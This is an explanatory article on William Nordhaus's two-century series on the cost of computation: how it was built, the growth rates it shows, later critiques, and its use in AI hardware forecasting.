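# Nordhaus's two-century series on the cost of computing and its use in AI forecasting

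## How Nordhaus measured the cost of computing

The Nordhaus series is a set of estimates of the cost of arithmetic, from a clerk with pencil and paper in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, first circulated it as a working paper, *The Progress of Computing* (September 2001), and published the final version in *The Journal of Economic History* as *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). Despite the later title, the series covers only a little over a century and a half, because it begins in 1850, which Nordhaus takes as the birth of modern computing.

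Nordhaus was asking a question about economic history. Most studies of computer prices started with the mainframes of the 1950s, and he wanted to know how recent progress compared with progress in the earlier eras of clerks and adding machines. AI forecasters can also use his series. If they have an estimate of how much computation an AI system would need, they can extend the price trend to project when that amount will become affordable.

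Nordhaus made his own forecast of what human-level computing capacity would cost in an early draft, *The Progress of Computing* (July 2001). Its closing section, "When Things Begin to Think", puts human capacity at about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second, roughly a million times the capacity of the best personal computer of the day. If trends continued, he wrote, a machine with that capacity would cost about $2,000 by 2025 and $1 by 2040. The revised draft of March 2002, which has the same title (Nordhaus 2002), moved the one-dollar date forward to 2035. The 2007 article gives no such dates and remarks only that computers were approaching the capacity of the human brain.

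Nordhaus also used data collected by AI forecasters. In July 2001 he drew heavily on figures for computing machines from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and also used a list from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both had compiled their data for books about machine intelligence. Nordhaus later checked Moravec's numbers against original sources, found some inaccurate, and replaced much of the early material.

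The versions differ in more than polish, and anyone quoting a figure needs to know which one it comes from.

| | Nordhaus, July 2001 | Nordhaus, March 2002 | Nordhaus, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 107 | 187 | 253 |
| Unit of computer power | MIPS-E (millions of instructions per second, equivalent) | UCP (units of computer power) | CPS (computations per second) |
| Hand speed, five-digit numbers | add in 10 seconds, multiply in 2 minutes | add in 10 seconds, multiply in 2 minutes | add in 7 seconds, multiply in 80 seconds |
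| Yearly depreciation given in the text | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Rough conversion | 2 to 3 MIPS-E per million FLOP/s | 2.5 UCP per FLOP/s | 475 CPS per FLOP/s |

### The unit

Computations per second (CPS) is a scale on which a person calculating by hand scores one. As a rough guide, Nordhaus says, you have one unit of computer power if you can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. A computation is the amount of work such a person does in a second, so an hour of hand calculation counts as 3,600 computations, whatever the sums. The VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s that the industry treated as its standard machine, scores about 150 million CPS.

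Nordhaus's estimate of manual computing power is less certain than his estimates for computers. In 2002 he rated a 1.7 GHz Dell at 75 billion times the computing power of a person, and in 2007 he rated a Dell of the same clock speed at 410 billion times. The Dell's rating relative to the VAX hardly changed between the two versions, so the difference comes almost entirely from a lower rating for the person, even though the person described in 2007 is faster. This problem affects any ratio that starts from manual calculation, but not comparisons between computers.

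### Five measures in one chain

No single test works for both an adding machine and a Pentium, so Nordhaus linked several measures into one series, using each for the machines it suited.

Nordhaus compared the oldest devices by addition time. Until the Second World War, virtually all commercial machines could only add, and their speeds can be compared as long as the numbers being added have the same length.

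To connect these machines with computers he took a formula from Moravec, who defined computing power as the information a machine delivers per second:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator estimates the information in one operation, in bits (binary digits). Word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once, and the standard word has 32, enough for a nine-digit number. Memory enters as a logarithm, so doubling it adds one bit. Nordhaus does not explain the constant 6. It presumably covers the choice of instruction, since Moravec assumed 32 possible instructions and choosing one takes five bits. The denominator is the average time per operation when a machine does seven additions for every multiplication.

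Nordhaus's inputs for a person show where the unit comes from. He assumes five-digit numbers, which give a word length of 16.6 bits, and a memory of 3.32 bits, or one decimal digit. These make the numerator about 16.0. He allows seven seconds for an addition and 80 for a multiplication, which make the denominator about 16.1, so the quotient is within 1% of one.

For computers from the 1940s to the early 1970s he also had an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, published in 1966. Knight collected speeds for five kinds of operation. He then weighted them by the mix he found in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs running on IBM machines. The 2007 article gives the index as

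10⁶ × [(word length − 7) × memory] ÷ [calculation time + input-output time]

Knight's index improves on Moravec's because he calibrated it to machines' actual performance and counted the time spent getting data in and out. Nordhaus printed Knight's formula with a square root over the whole fraction in 2002, but without the root in 2007. Quadrupling a machine's memory doubles its score with the root and quadruples it without. The omission looks like a misprint, because the 2002 appendix works from Knight's index values, rescaled to fit, and for many machines averages them with Moravec's.

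The fourth measure, MIPS, stands for millions of instructions per second. In its simple form, it equals the clock rate divided by the number of cycles per instruction, then by a million. It ignores word length and whether the instruction is an easy addition or a hard division. In 2002, Nordhaus compared using it to judging an engine by its RPM. Later MIPS ratings instead give a machine's speed on a short test program called Dhrystone, relative to the VAX, which counts as one MIPS.

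For recent machines, Nordhaus relied on benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. The main one, SPEC2000, comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation and consists of 26 programs, including chess, file compression, image recognition, weather modelling and quantum chromodynamics. Nordhaus criticized such suites for giving their tasks equal weight, regardless of what people use computers for. He thought families probably didn't use theirs for quantum chromodynamics, for example.

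A chained index like this can drift because each splice can add a little error. As a check, Nordhaus had his colleague Ray Fair run a small program on a 1.7 GHz Dell, which did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. By Moravec's formula, those times gave the machine 470 billion times the computing power of a person, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The two figures are close for a chain of this length, though the check covers only addition and multiplication, the two operations a clerk can also do.

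Nordhaus's series agreed less closely with WorldBench, a test by the magazine *PC World* built on ordinary PC applications. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew faster in his data than on WorldBench, and the difference compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over the decade. Nordhaus still thought the series, if anything, understates progress, because a modern computer does many things that no earlier machine could do at any price.

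### The machines

Nordhaus had decent records for those of the 253 devices that were built after 1945. His data up to 1961 came largely from surveys by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, which documented machines from the ENIAC onward in detail. Knight's studies cover 1945 to 1966, and a list compiled by John McCallum runs to 2003. Nordhaus evaluated the remaining machines himself.

Nordhaus's new contribution was the data on early devices, which is much less reliable than the later data. With the help of Eric Weese, also at Yale, he found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for 12 of them. Published estimates for the same machine differed by up to a factor of three. Many machines could not multiply, so he assumed they would do it by repeated addition. He assigned a memory of one word to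 devices that only counted upward.

The figures for hand calculation came from Moravec, from Nordhaus's own tests and from a 1909 booklet by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company. Burroughs, which had a commercial interest in the comparison, reported that a clerk who needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand could do it in a minute and a half on one of its machines.

The abacus posed a different problem because its speed depends so much on the user. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, and his addition times imply that he was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand. The lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence implies a speed only 10% faster than hand calculation. The charts in the 2007 article show the abacus as used by a novice.

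Nordhaus also had to use judgement in setting prices. According to the notes to the 2002 appendix, EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, cost somewhere between £2,500 and a million dollars. Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000 because he had nothing better. For the Zuse Z1, a German machine of 1938, he had only the cost of rebuilding it in 1989. Errors of this size have little effect on a trend spanning many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they make any single early data point a poor basis for an argument.

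### From the price of a machine to the cost of a computation

Economists usually track computer prices with a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality by putting a value on characteristics such as memory and disk size. Nordhaus priced the work itself. He charged each machine a user cost of capital, meaning the yearly cost of owning it: 10% of the purchase price for interest, after inflation, and 10% for depreciation. He assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, which is 7.2 million seconds, and added estimated operating costs. Written out, that gives

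cost per million computations = (20% of price + yearly operating costs) ÷ (7.2 million × speed in millions of CPS)

Nordhaus does not print the formula in this form, but it reproduces entries in his 2002 appendix. The appendix lists a Dell Dimension 4300S with a price of $998 and a rating of 2,760 million units of work per second. Dividing a fifth of the price by the work done in 7.2 million seconds at that speed gives 1.0 × 10^-8 dollars per million units, which matches the listed capital cost. The 2002 text gives a depreciation rate of 20%, which would make the figure 50% larger, so the table already followed the 2007 assumptions. Operating costs were higher than the capital cost and bring the total to 2.7 × 10^-8 dollars.

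Nordhaus's 2007 article gives the cost of a million computations, but labels it in dollars "per MCPS", or per million computations per second, which sounds like the price of a machine that can do a million computations every second. The research group AI Impacts later had doubts about the scale for related reasons. The row for manual calculation shows what the label means. It lists 278 hours of labour and $458 in 2006 dollars, and 278 hours is about a million seconds, the time a person at one CPS needs for a million computations. The implied wage is about $1.65 an hour in 2006 prices, which is plausible for a nineteenth-century clerk. In July 2001 Nordhaus had labelled the equivalent column more clearly, as total cost per million calculations.

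The two readings give very different numbers for a hypothetical $1,000 personal computer that runs at 2 trillion CPS, about the speed of the best PC in Nordhaus's list for 2006. Its purchase price works out to $0.0005 per million CPS of capacity. The cost of using it is $200 a year spread over 7.2 million seconds, or about $1.4 × 10^-11 per million computations before operating costs. A forecaster who confused the two numbers would be wrong by a factor of 36 million. Operating costs like those of the 2002 Dell, about $340 a year in 1996 prices, would bring the cost of use to roughly $4 × 10^-11 per million computations, compared with Nordhaus's own 2006 figure of $6 × 10^-11.

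The assumption about hours matters more to a forecaster than it did to Nordhaus. He points out that the cost falls so much over the whole series (by a factor of about seven trillion) that an error of 10% or 20% in costing a machine is negligible. Errors matter more when estimating the cost in a given year. A computer that runs day and night works 8,760 hours a year, which makes the capital cost of each computation 4.4 times lower than under his assumption. His depreciation rate of 10%, on the other hand, understates the capital cost, because it is low for a machine whose replacements get cheaper so fast. His first draft used three times that rate.

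### Conversion to FLOP per dollar

AI forecasters usually measure computation in FLOP. To place supercomputers on his scale, Nordhaus used what he called a rough ratio of 475 CPS for each FLOP per second, which makes one floating-point operation equivalent to nearly eight minutes of hand calculation. He did not express his prices in FLOP per dollar, but the same ratio can be used to convert them. At $6 × 10^-11 per million computations, a dollar in 2006 bought about 1.7 × 10^16 computations, which divided by 475 is about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP.

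That estimate is only as accurate as the ratio used to derive it. The ratios in the earlier drafts, restated with the VAX at 150 million CPS, are between 300 and 450 CPS per FLOP per second. The lowest would raise the estimate to about 5.6 × 10^13. The estimate also counts work done over a machine's life, so comparing it with a figure in FLOP *per second* per dollar, which measures capacity bought, requires assuming a lifetime and a rate of use.

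### Growth rates and halving times

All growth rates in the 2007 article are logarithmic, meaning that they measure the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. Logarithmic and ordinary rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but they differ noticeably at the rates found in computing. In Nordhaus's example, something that doubles every year grows at 100% in ordinary terms and 69.3% in logarithmic terms. A logarithmic rate *g* equals an ordinary rate of e^*g* − 1, so 45% becomes about 57%.

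Logarithmic rates are symmetrical. If computing per dollar rises at a logarithmic 45% a year, the price of computing falls at the same logarithmic rate, whereas in ordinary terms computing per dollar rises 57% and the price falls 36%. The halving time, the number of years it takes for the price of a fixed amount of computation to drop by half, is 0.693 divided by the logarithmic rate, or about a year and a half at 45%.

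Growth rates from different versions of the series are comparable only after conversion to the same basis. In 2002 Nordhaus put growth in computer power since 1940 at close to 50% a year, compounded annually. The 2007 article gives 45% a year since 1945, which is faster than the 2002 figure once converted to an annually compounded rate.

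## What the series shows from 1850 to 2006

By 2006 a fast personal computer had about two trillion times the computing power of a person working by hand in 1850. The gain is even larger when Nordhaus measures it against prices or wages.

| Measure, 1850 to 2006 | Improvement | Average logarithmic growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer power | 2.05 trillion times | 18.3% |
| Computation per constant dollar | 7.1 trillion times | 19.1% |
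| Computation per hour's wage | 73 trillion times | 20.6% |

The price of computation fell by a factor about 3.5 times the gain in speed because, after inflation, an hour on a 2006 computer cost less than a third as much as an hour of a clerk's time in 1850. Real wages rose about tenfold over the period, so computation became cheaper relative to labour by a further factor of about ten.

These totals are approximate. The abstract of the 2007 article gives a range of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, and the conclusion gives a gain per constant dollar of about two trillion, which is the table's figure for speed. Nordhaus's 2002 totals were 12 to 27 times smaller, partly because he rated hand calculation higher at the time. A forecaster can tolerate this imprecision, since a factor of 3.5 is about two years of progress at the pace of the late 1990s. The average growth rate of roughly 20% a year is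 a bigger problem because it combines nearly a century of slow change with sixty years of very fast change.

### The break around 1945 and the uneven decades after it

Nordhaus used 235 observations to estimate how fast the price of computation fell in each period. He fitted a spline, a line made of joined straight segments, to the logarithm of the price. The line can change slope in 1945 and every ten years after that, and the slope of each segment is the logarithmic rate at which the price fell.

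| Period | Yearly fall in price (logarithmic) | Same rate as ordinary growth in computation per dollar | Halving time | t-statistic for the change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | about 115 years | none |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 57% | 1.5 years | 6.8 |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 53% | 1.6 years | 0.2 |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 44% | 1.9 years | 0.6 |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 24% | 3.2 years | 1.9 |
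| 1985–95 | 74% | 110% | 0.9 years | 6.3 |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 84% | 1.1 years | 1.2 |

The last column gives the size of each change in slope divided by its standard error. Statisticians usually want a value of about two before they treat a change as real. By that standard, the data firmly support only two changes, the accelerations of 1945 and 1985. The slowdown up to 1985 is less certain, and the drop from 74% to 61% after 1995 could easily be noise.

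The rate before 1945 has a standard error of one percentage point, so Nordhaus could not distinguish it from zero. His median costs do fall a little in those years, from $458 per million computations by hand to $146 for late nineteenth-century devices and $92 for those of 1900 to 1939, all in 2006 dollars. Growth of around 3% a year in this era, he thought, was probably close to that of the economy as a whole. (The same list of medians prints $76.40 for the 1950s, three times the 1940s figure. This must be a misprint for about $0.76, the only value that fits the growth rates he reports on either side of it.)

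Nordhaus also searched for the year in which a break fits best and found 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. In 2002 he had put the break at 1940. Both dates fall in the years when engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs.

The series therefore provides no single historical rate to extrapolate. At the 1975–85 rate, the price of computation falls about ninefold in a decade, while at the 1985–95 rate it falls about 1,700-fold. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous ten years' trend would have been wrong by a factor of nearly 200 by 1995. Averages over longer periods hide this variation and still depend on the years chosen. Nordhaus gives 45% a year for the whole period since 1945, 37% for 1945 to 1980 and 64% after 1980.

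The postwar average happens to match a popular version of Moore's Law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation about the number of transistors on a chip. That version has a doubling every 18 months, which is 46% a year in logarithmic terms. But computing was getting cheaper at nearly that rate two decades before Moore published his observation in 1965, and from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's Law would imply. Chip density and computing performance are different measures, so a forecast for one does not apply to the other.

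Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s or date it precisely. The spline is slowest in 1975–85, but the decade medians slow earlier, and the 2002 draft describes relative stagnation from 1960 to 1980. A change in the kind of machine may have contributed. In the 2002 draft, the typical computer of 1980 is an early microprocessor machine with about a third of the power of the typical 1970 computer, although its computations cost roughly an eighth as much. Nordhaus does not offer this as an explanation, and it would explain slow growth in speed better than slow falls in price.

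### How far the checks support these rates

Ray Fair's timing test came within 15% of the chained index, which supports Nordhaus's figure for total growth. An error of that size spread over sixty years would change the average growth rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. But the test compares the two ends of the series, so it cannot show whether Nordhaus put the growth in the right decades.

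Comparisons between benchmarks test the growth rates more directly. Nordhaus and Eric Weese took 30 machines tested between December 1998 and November 1999 and scored them on WorldBench and on SYSmark98, a test built on 14 office and other applications. The two benchmarks ranked the machines almost identically, but performance per dollar grew 38% a year on SYSmark98 and 24% on WorldBench, and the publishers could not tell Nordhaus why. WorldBench and SPEC gave much closer rates, 66% and 67%, but on only seven machines. Over the decade to 2002, WorldBench and Nordhaus's own data gave yearly rates of 52% and 62%. These imply halving times of 1.3 and 1.1 years, and a forecaster would have had reason to consider both.

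Official price indexes differ much more from the series. In Nordhaus's comparison, US government indexes showed real computer prices falling between 18% and 31% a year, depending on the index and the period. His price of computer power fell 51% a year from 1969 to 2005 and 58% a year from 1990 to 2002. Over 35 years, a gap like this compounds to a factor of more than 10,000.

He gives two explanations. The first is that government statisticians built their hedonic indexes from the characteristics and prices of components. One such index for desktop computers used clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine had features such as a DVD drive or speakers, but did not measure how fast it completed a task. If component prices don't reflect what the components add to performance, the index is inaccurate. In 2002 Nordhaus had pointed to signs of this in a study by Ernst Berndt, Zvi Griliches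 and Neal Rappaport, where the estimated values of memory and disk size switched between positive and negative from year to year.

The second explanation, which he considered more important, is that a computer now does much more than compute. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. The rest paid for things such as disks, ports, software and assembly, whose prices had probably fallen more slowly. A hedonic index includes those prices in its average. Nordhaus's series instead counts the whole $809 as the cost of computation, which slightly understates how fast computation got cheaper. In his example, removing the extras would raise the yearly decline over four decades from 45% to 48%.

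Part of the gap may come from mixing ordinary and logarithmic rates. For desktop computers in the 1990s, Nordhaus's comparison includes a 37% yearly decline from Paul Chwelos, who did take performance into account. Chwelos's own figure, as quoted in the 2002 draft, was an ordinary decline of about 35% before adjusting for inflation. If the 37% is also an ordinary rate, it equals about 46% in logarithmic terms, and much of the difference from Nordhaus disappears. The performance series is still the better choice for forecasting the cost of a fixed amount of arithmetic, because the official indexes measure the value of whole computers.

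Nordhaus believes the series understates progress, and he supports this by comparing two imaginary price indexes. An index covering only addition, the main job of the early machines, would fall about as fast as his series, since computer power grew at nearly the same rate as addition speed. An index covering the tasks of a modern computer, which were impossible in 1900, would fall faster. The true decline should lie between the two or beyond his figure. In 2002 he was less sure that the argument held after 1990, when benchmarks began to diverge. The argument also matters more for economic history than for AI forecasting, because a computer's ability to play video does not make a given number of multiplications any cheaper.

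Nordhaus left out the cost and productivity of software and networks, a more serious omission for anyone interested in what computers can accomplish. It hardly matters for an adding machine, which needed little more than a roll of paper. But for modern computers, the series measures raw capacity and misses any gain from better programs. His prices also describe ordinary machines. An IBM supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell.

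### One break or continuous acceleration

Nordhaus reads the series as showing that computing barely progressed until about 1945 and then improved exponentially, at a rate that varied from decade to decade. The series can also be read as showing progress that sped up all along, in which case the apparent break is just the part of a smooth curve where growth becomes easy to see.

The second reading is at least as old as the first. In *What Next?*, the text of his Turing Award lecture, Microsoft computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) plotted performance per dollar from data collected by Moravec, Larry Roberts and Gordon Bell. He saw three growth curves, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after 1985. He wrote that progress seemed to be accelerating, though he noted that people disagreed about whether this would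 last.

Gray's doubling times convert to logarithmic rates of about 10%, 30% and 69% a year. From 1955 onward they are close to Nordhaus's, as expected, since both started with Moravec's data. For the early machines, Gray's seven-year doubling time implies that computation became more than 200 times cheaper between 1890 and 1945, whereas Nordhaus's regression shows its cost falling by less than half. Some of the difference arises because Gray ran his first curve to 1960, which averaged 15 years of electronic computing into the era of adding machines.

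Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the question statistically, on a different database compiled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee. They studied six measures covering storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without cost, and kept only the machines that set a new record. Their main model for performance *y* in year *t* is

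ln *y* = (1/λ) × ln[1 + λ(α + β*t*)]

α and β set the level and the slope, and λ sets the curvature. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary exponential growth. When λ is negative, growth speeds up and the doubling time shrinks each year by a constant amount, 0.693 times the size of λ. If λ were −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shorten by about 0.07 years every year. Eventually the doubling time reaches zero and the formula gives infinite performance, which is physically impossible, so such a trend has to end.

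In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a single exponential. They then tried two exponentials joined at one break, a model similar to Nordhaus's account, and this also fit better than the single exponential in every case. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-exponential model did slightly better than the smooth curve for five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to choose between them.

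Nagy and colleagues nevertheless objected to breaks on methodological grounds, because an analyst who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third and may forecast poorly as a result. They explicitly disagreed with Nordhaus and declined to treat their own breakpoints as technological revolutions. Their objection is fair when applied to a spline with six changes of slope, four of them weakly supported. The 1945 break is better supported because it has both a large t-statistic and an independent historical explanation.

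Forecasts depend heavily on whether growth is assumed to be exponential or accelerating. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, extends a chart by Kurzweil that starts in 1900. Computation would become roughly 10 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 with ordinary exponential growth, and about 1,000 times cheaper with the accelerating curve. The second projection requires a logarithmic rate of about 99% a year for seven years, well above the 74% of the fastest decade in Nordhaus's series. The accelerating curve was fitted by eye with one new data point, a graphics card, so the projection is imprecise even if the underlying idea is right.

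Commenters also objected that transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms and that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that prices can fall through cheaper manufacturing even if chips stop improving. Another commenter pointed to a list of machines in which successive 100-fold improvements had taken six, nine and then 11 years, so progress had slowed rather than accelerated.

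Nordhaus's rates do not fit a smoothly accelerating curve very well. After 1945 the halving time lengthened from 1.5 years to 3.2 before it dropped to 0.9. The LessWrong post answers this sort of evidence by arguing that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, and that the acceleration appears only across several technologies. That could be true, but it makes the claim of acceleration harder to test unless its supporters say how long a slow stretch may last.

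Better records of early machines would help to tell the readings apart, since one implies a nearly flat line before the war and the other a gentle upward curve, but Nordhaus has too few reliable records from before 1940 to settle this. The readings can also be tested by how well they predict later data. One commenter on LessWrong asked what a backtest would show if a curve were fitted only to data up to some past date and then compared with what followed. On Nordhaus's rates, a curve fitted to 1945–85 would have predicted slower growth and missed the boom that came next. Prices after 2006 provide a new test, because continued acceleration requires halving times to drop below a year and keep shrinking.

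### What Nordhaus inferred about brains and growth

To compare computers with the brain, Nordhaus used an estimate of human capacity from Moravec and Kurzweil. In 2002 he assumed that computing would keep improving by 80% a year, so that supercomputers would match human storage and computing capacity within six years. His price forecasts don't quite fit that rate, because at 80% a year the price would take about 13 years to fall from $2,000 in 2025 to $1, reaching it in 2038 instead of 2035 as he forecast.

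He used the comparison to argue that, if machines with human capabilities might soon cost almost nothing, economists should give high priority to studying the organisation of such an economy. In 2007 he explained why cheap computation had not yet transformed the economy. How much any kind of capital contributes to growth depends on its share of the total capital stock as well as on how fast it improves. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of US capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so even very rapid improvement in them had little effect on the whole economy.

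Nordhaus returned to the subject in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which first circulated in 2015. He examined the hypothesis that information technology and AI will cross some boundary after which economic growth keeps accelerating. According to the introduction, which an investment blog reposted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), the cost of computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Nordhaus thought that chip speeds might have begun to improve more slowly, but that parallel computing, cloud services and better software had apparently made up for this in many applications.

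This time Nordhaus checked US data for other economic changes that would have to be happening if a singularity were near, rather than extrapolating the price of computing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises six of his tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
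| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising about 0.5% a year, which leaves roughly a century to go |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices were falling slowly, except for computers |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was shrinking slowly |
| Information capital comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need more than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

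Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near, and proposed the tests as early warning signs. The results show that computing can be very cheap for decades while the economy grows at an ordinary rate, which counts against predicting a date for economic transformation from his price curve alone.

The tests are weaker evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Based on economic arguments of this kind alone, one participant in the forum discussion put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably under 50%, but still gave some weight to an early one. The participant also objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. The hypothesis itself also poses a problem, because if growth takes off only after AI crosses a threshold, productivity, wages and capital shares could look normal until shortly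 before it does. The tests would give useful warning of a gradual change, in which machines replace labour sector by sector, but little or none of a sudden one.

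## How AI Impacts used the series, and how prices moved after 2006

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares Nordhaus's series with three others to examine how well established the long-run trend in hardware prices is. It uses a 2001 version of his working paper, which estimates that the computation a dollar buys had grown 55% a year since 1940, or roughly tenfold every five years.

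| Series | Main source of data | Measure | Years per tenfold gain, long run | Years per tenfold gain, most recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Moravec | Standard operations, roughly equal to MIPS | 5.3 | 4 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | McCallum | MIPS | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | McCallum | FLOP/s | 7.7 | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | Koh and Magee | MIPS | 5.2 | 4 |
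| Wikipedia | its own list | FLOP/s | 3.9 | 3 |

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made their estimates for a report on whole brain emulation, the idea of running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended an existing dataset to 2014. The Wikipedia figures come from a table of hardware that could supply a billion FLOP/s cheaply. AI Impacts found that table dubious because many of its entries lacked citations or detail. It also could not verify the 2015 price, which was less than a tenth of the prices it had found elsewhere. Since the table had only two entries from before 1990, AI Impacts relied on Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7-year figure for the long-run trend in FLOP/s.

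The three long-run figures for MIPS or its equivalent are close together, but this confirms Nordhaus less strongly than independent series would, because the series share data. In July 2001 Nordhaus drew heavily on Moravec's list, and so did Koh and Magee, whose data Muehlhauser and Rieber extended. If Moravec had the price of a machine wrong, the same error could appear in both series. Nagy and colleagues also took their data from Koh and Magee, so their work is not a separate check on the underlying prices.

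Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 5.6 years is better evidence, because it uses McCallum's data, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's. It therefore gives some independent support to Nordhaus's 2001 figure, but less to his later versions, since by March 2002 he was using McCallum's data for recent machines. AI Impacts suspected that even the apparently independent series drew on similar sources, and suggested that someone check Moravec's data because so many people had reused it.

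Nordhaus's revisions suggest that Moravec's errors had little effect on the postwar average. Although Nordhaus replaced much of the early material, the time for a tenfold gain since the 1940s changed little, from 5.3 years in 2001 to about 5.8 in the 2002 draft and 5.1 in the 2007 article. The average is therefore fairly secure, though the agreement between studies is only weak further evidence for it. The series differ much more for the period before 1940. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show a tenfold gain about every 20 years, whereas in 2001 Nordhaus found that computation had become slightly more expensive.

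### The scale of Nordhaus's prices

AI Impacts also noticed that the prices on Nordhaus's main chart differed from those in other sources, such as Moravec, by around seven orders of magnitude. It concluded that he had probably mislabelled the axis. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018), which republishes his figures as a spreadsheet, repeats the warning and adds that the group had not had time to look into it.

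The likely explanation is that Nordhaus plotted the cost of performing a million operations, while the other sources give the price of a machine that can perform a million operations per second. Under his 2007 costing method, the two differ by a factor of 3.6 × 10^7, or about 7.6 orders of magnitude. The July 2001 draft puts the yearly cost of owning a machine at 40% of its price, twice the later figure, which halves the factor. Operating costs reduce it further, because they add to the cost of a computation but not to the price of the machine.

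The July 2001 draft supports this explanation, because Nordhaus gives costs per million calculations in his tables but labels the same costs on the chart as per MIPS-E, a unit of speed. His typical computer of 2001 cost $1,730 and ran at 3,100 MIPS-E, or about 56 cents per MIPS-E of capacity. The table lists $0.000000043 per million calculations, which is 13 million times smaller. For his typical machine of 1950, the ratio is 12 million. The March 2002 appendix lists capital costs separately from operating costs, and the ratio for the ENIAC there is the full 36 million.

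This is still an inference, since AI Impacts left the question open. If it is right, it does not affect the long-run growth rates, because dividing every price by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. But the ratio varies somewhat between machines, so the two measures can give different rates for a single decade. For the typical computer of 1970, the ratio is only 3.6 million, probably because operating costs were high relative to the purchase price.

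The unit matters much more to someone who takes a price from the dataset, because an error of seven orders of magnitude equals 36 years of progress at Nordhaus's postwar rate.

### Processors after 2006

At the end of Nordhaus's series, the price of computation was halving about every 1.1 years. Later studies find halving times of about two years or more in nearly every case, whereas continued acceleration would have brought the halving time below a year.

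The closest thing to a continuation of the series is *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), by Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton of the University of Cambridge. They obtained Nordhaus's workbook and applied his spline method to data for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. They measured performance with SPEC benchmarks, as Nordhaus had for recent machines, but used the prices of chips instead of whole computers, so their series is not directly comparable with his.

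Measured in base-10 logarithms, the reported declines in the cost of computation are 19.5% a year from 2000 to 2005, 9.0% from 2005 to 2015 and 1.4% from 2015 to 2022. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, so these rates can't be compared directly with his. The first equals 45% a year on his scale. At the three rates, a tenfold fall in cost takes about five, 11 and 71 years respectively.

The 71-year figure probably exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, including one that times a single floating-point task, on which the cost of computation rose by about 15% a year after 2015. Without that benchmark, the average implies a tenfold fall in about 26 years. On the two benchmarks that measure how many tasks a machine completes in a given time, costs fell at a rate of tenfold every 20 to 24 years or so. These benchmarks capture more of the benefit of putting several processors, or cores,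 on one chip.

Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 as a breakpoint because engineers could no longer fit more transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption, as they had until about 2004. Heat then limited how fast chips could run, and further gains depended more on adding cores. Computation on CPUs still became around 100 times cheaper between 2000 and 2022, but at the rate Nordhaus found for 1995–2006, it would have become more than 600,000 times cheaper.

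### Graphics chips

CPUs matter less to AI forecasters than they used to. From around 2010, machine-learning researchers increasingly used graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for video and carry out many calculations in parallel. When AI Impacts studied hardware prices again in late 2017, it covered only GPUs because it found them substantially cheaper per FLOP/s than CPUs, supercomputers or cloud computing.

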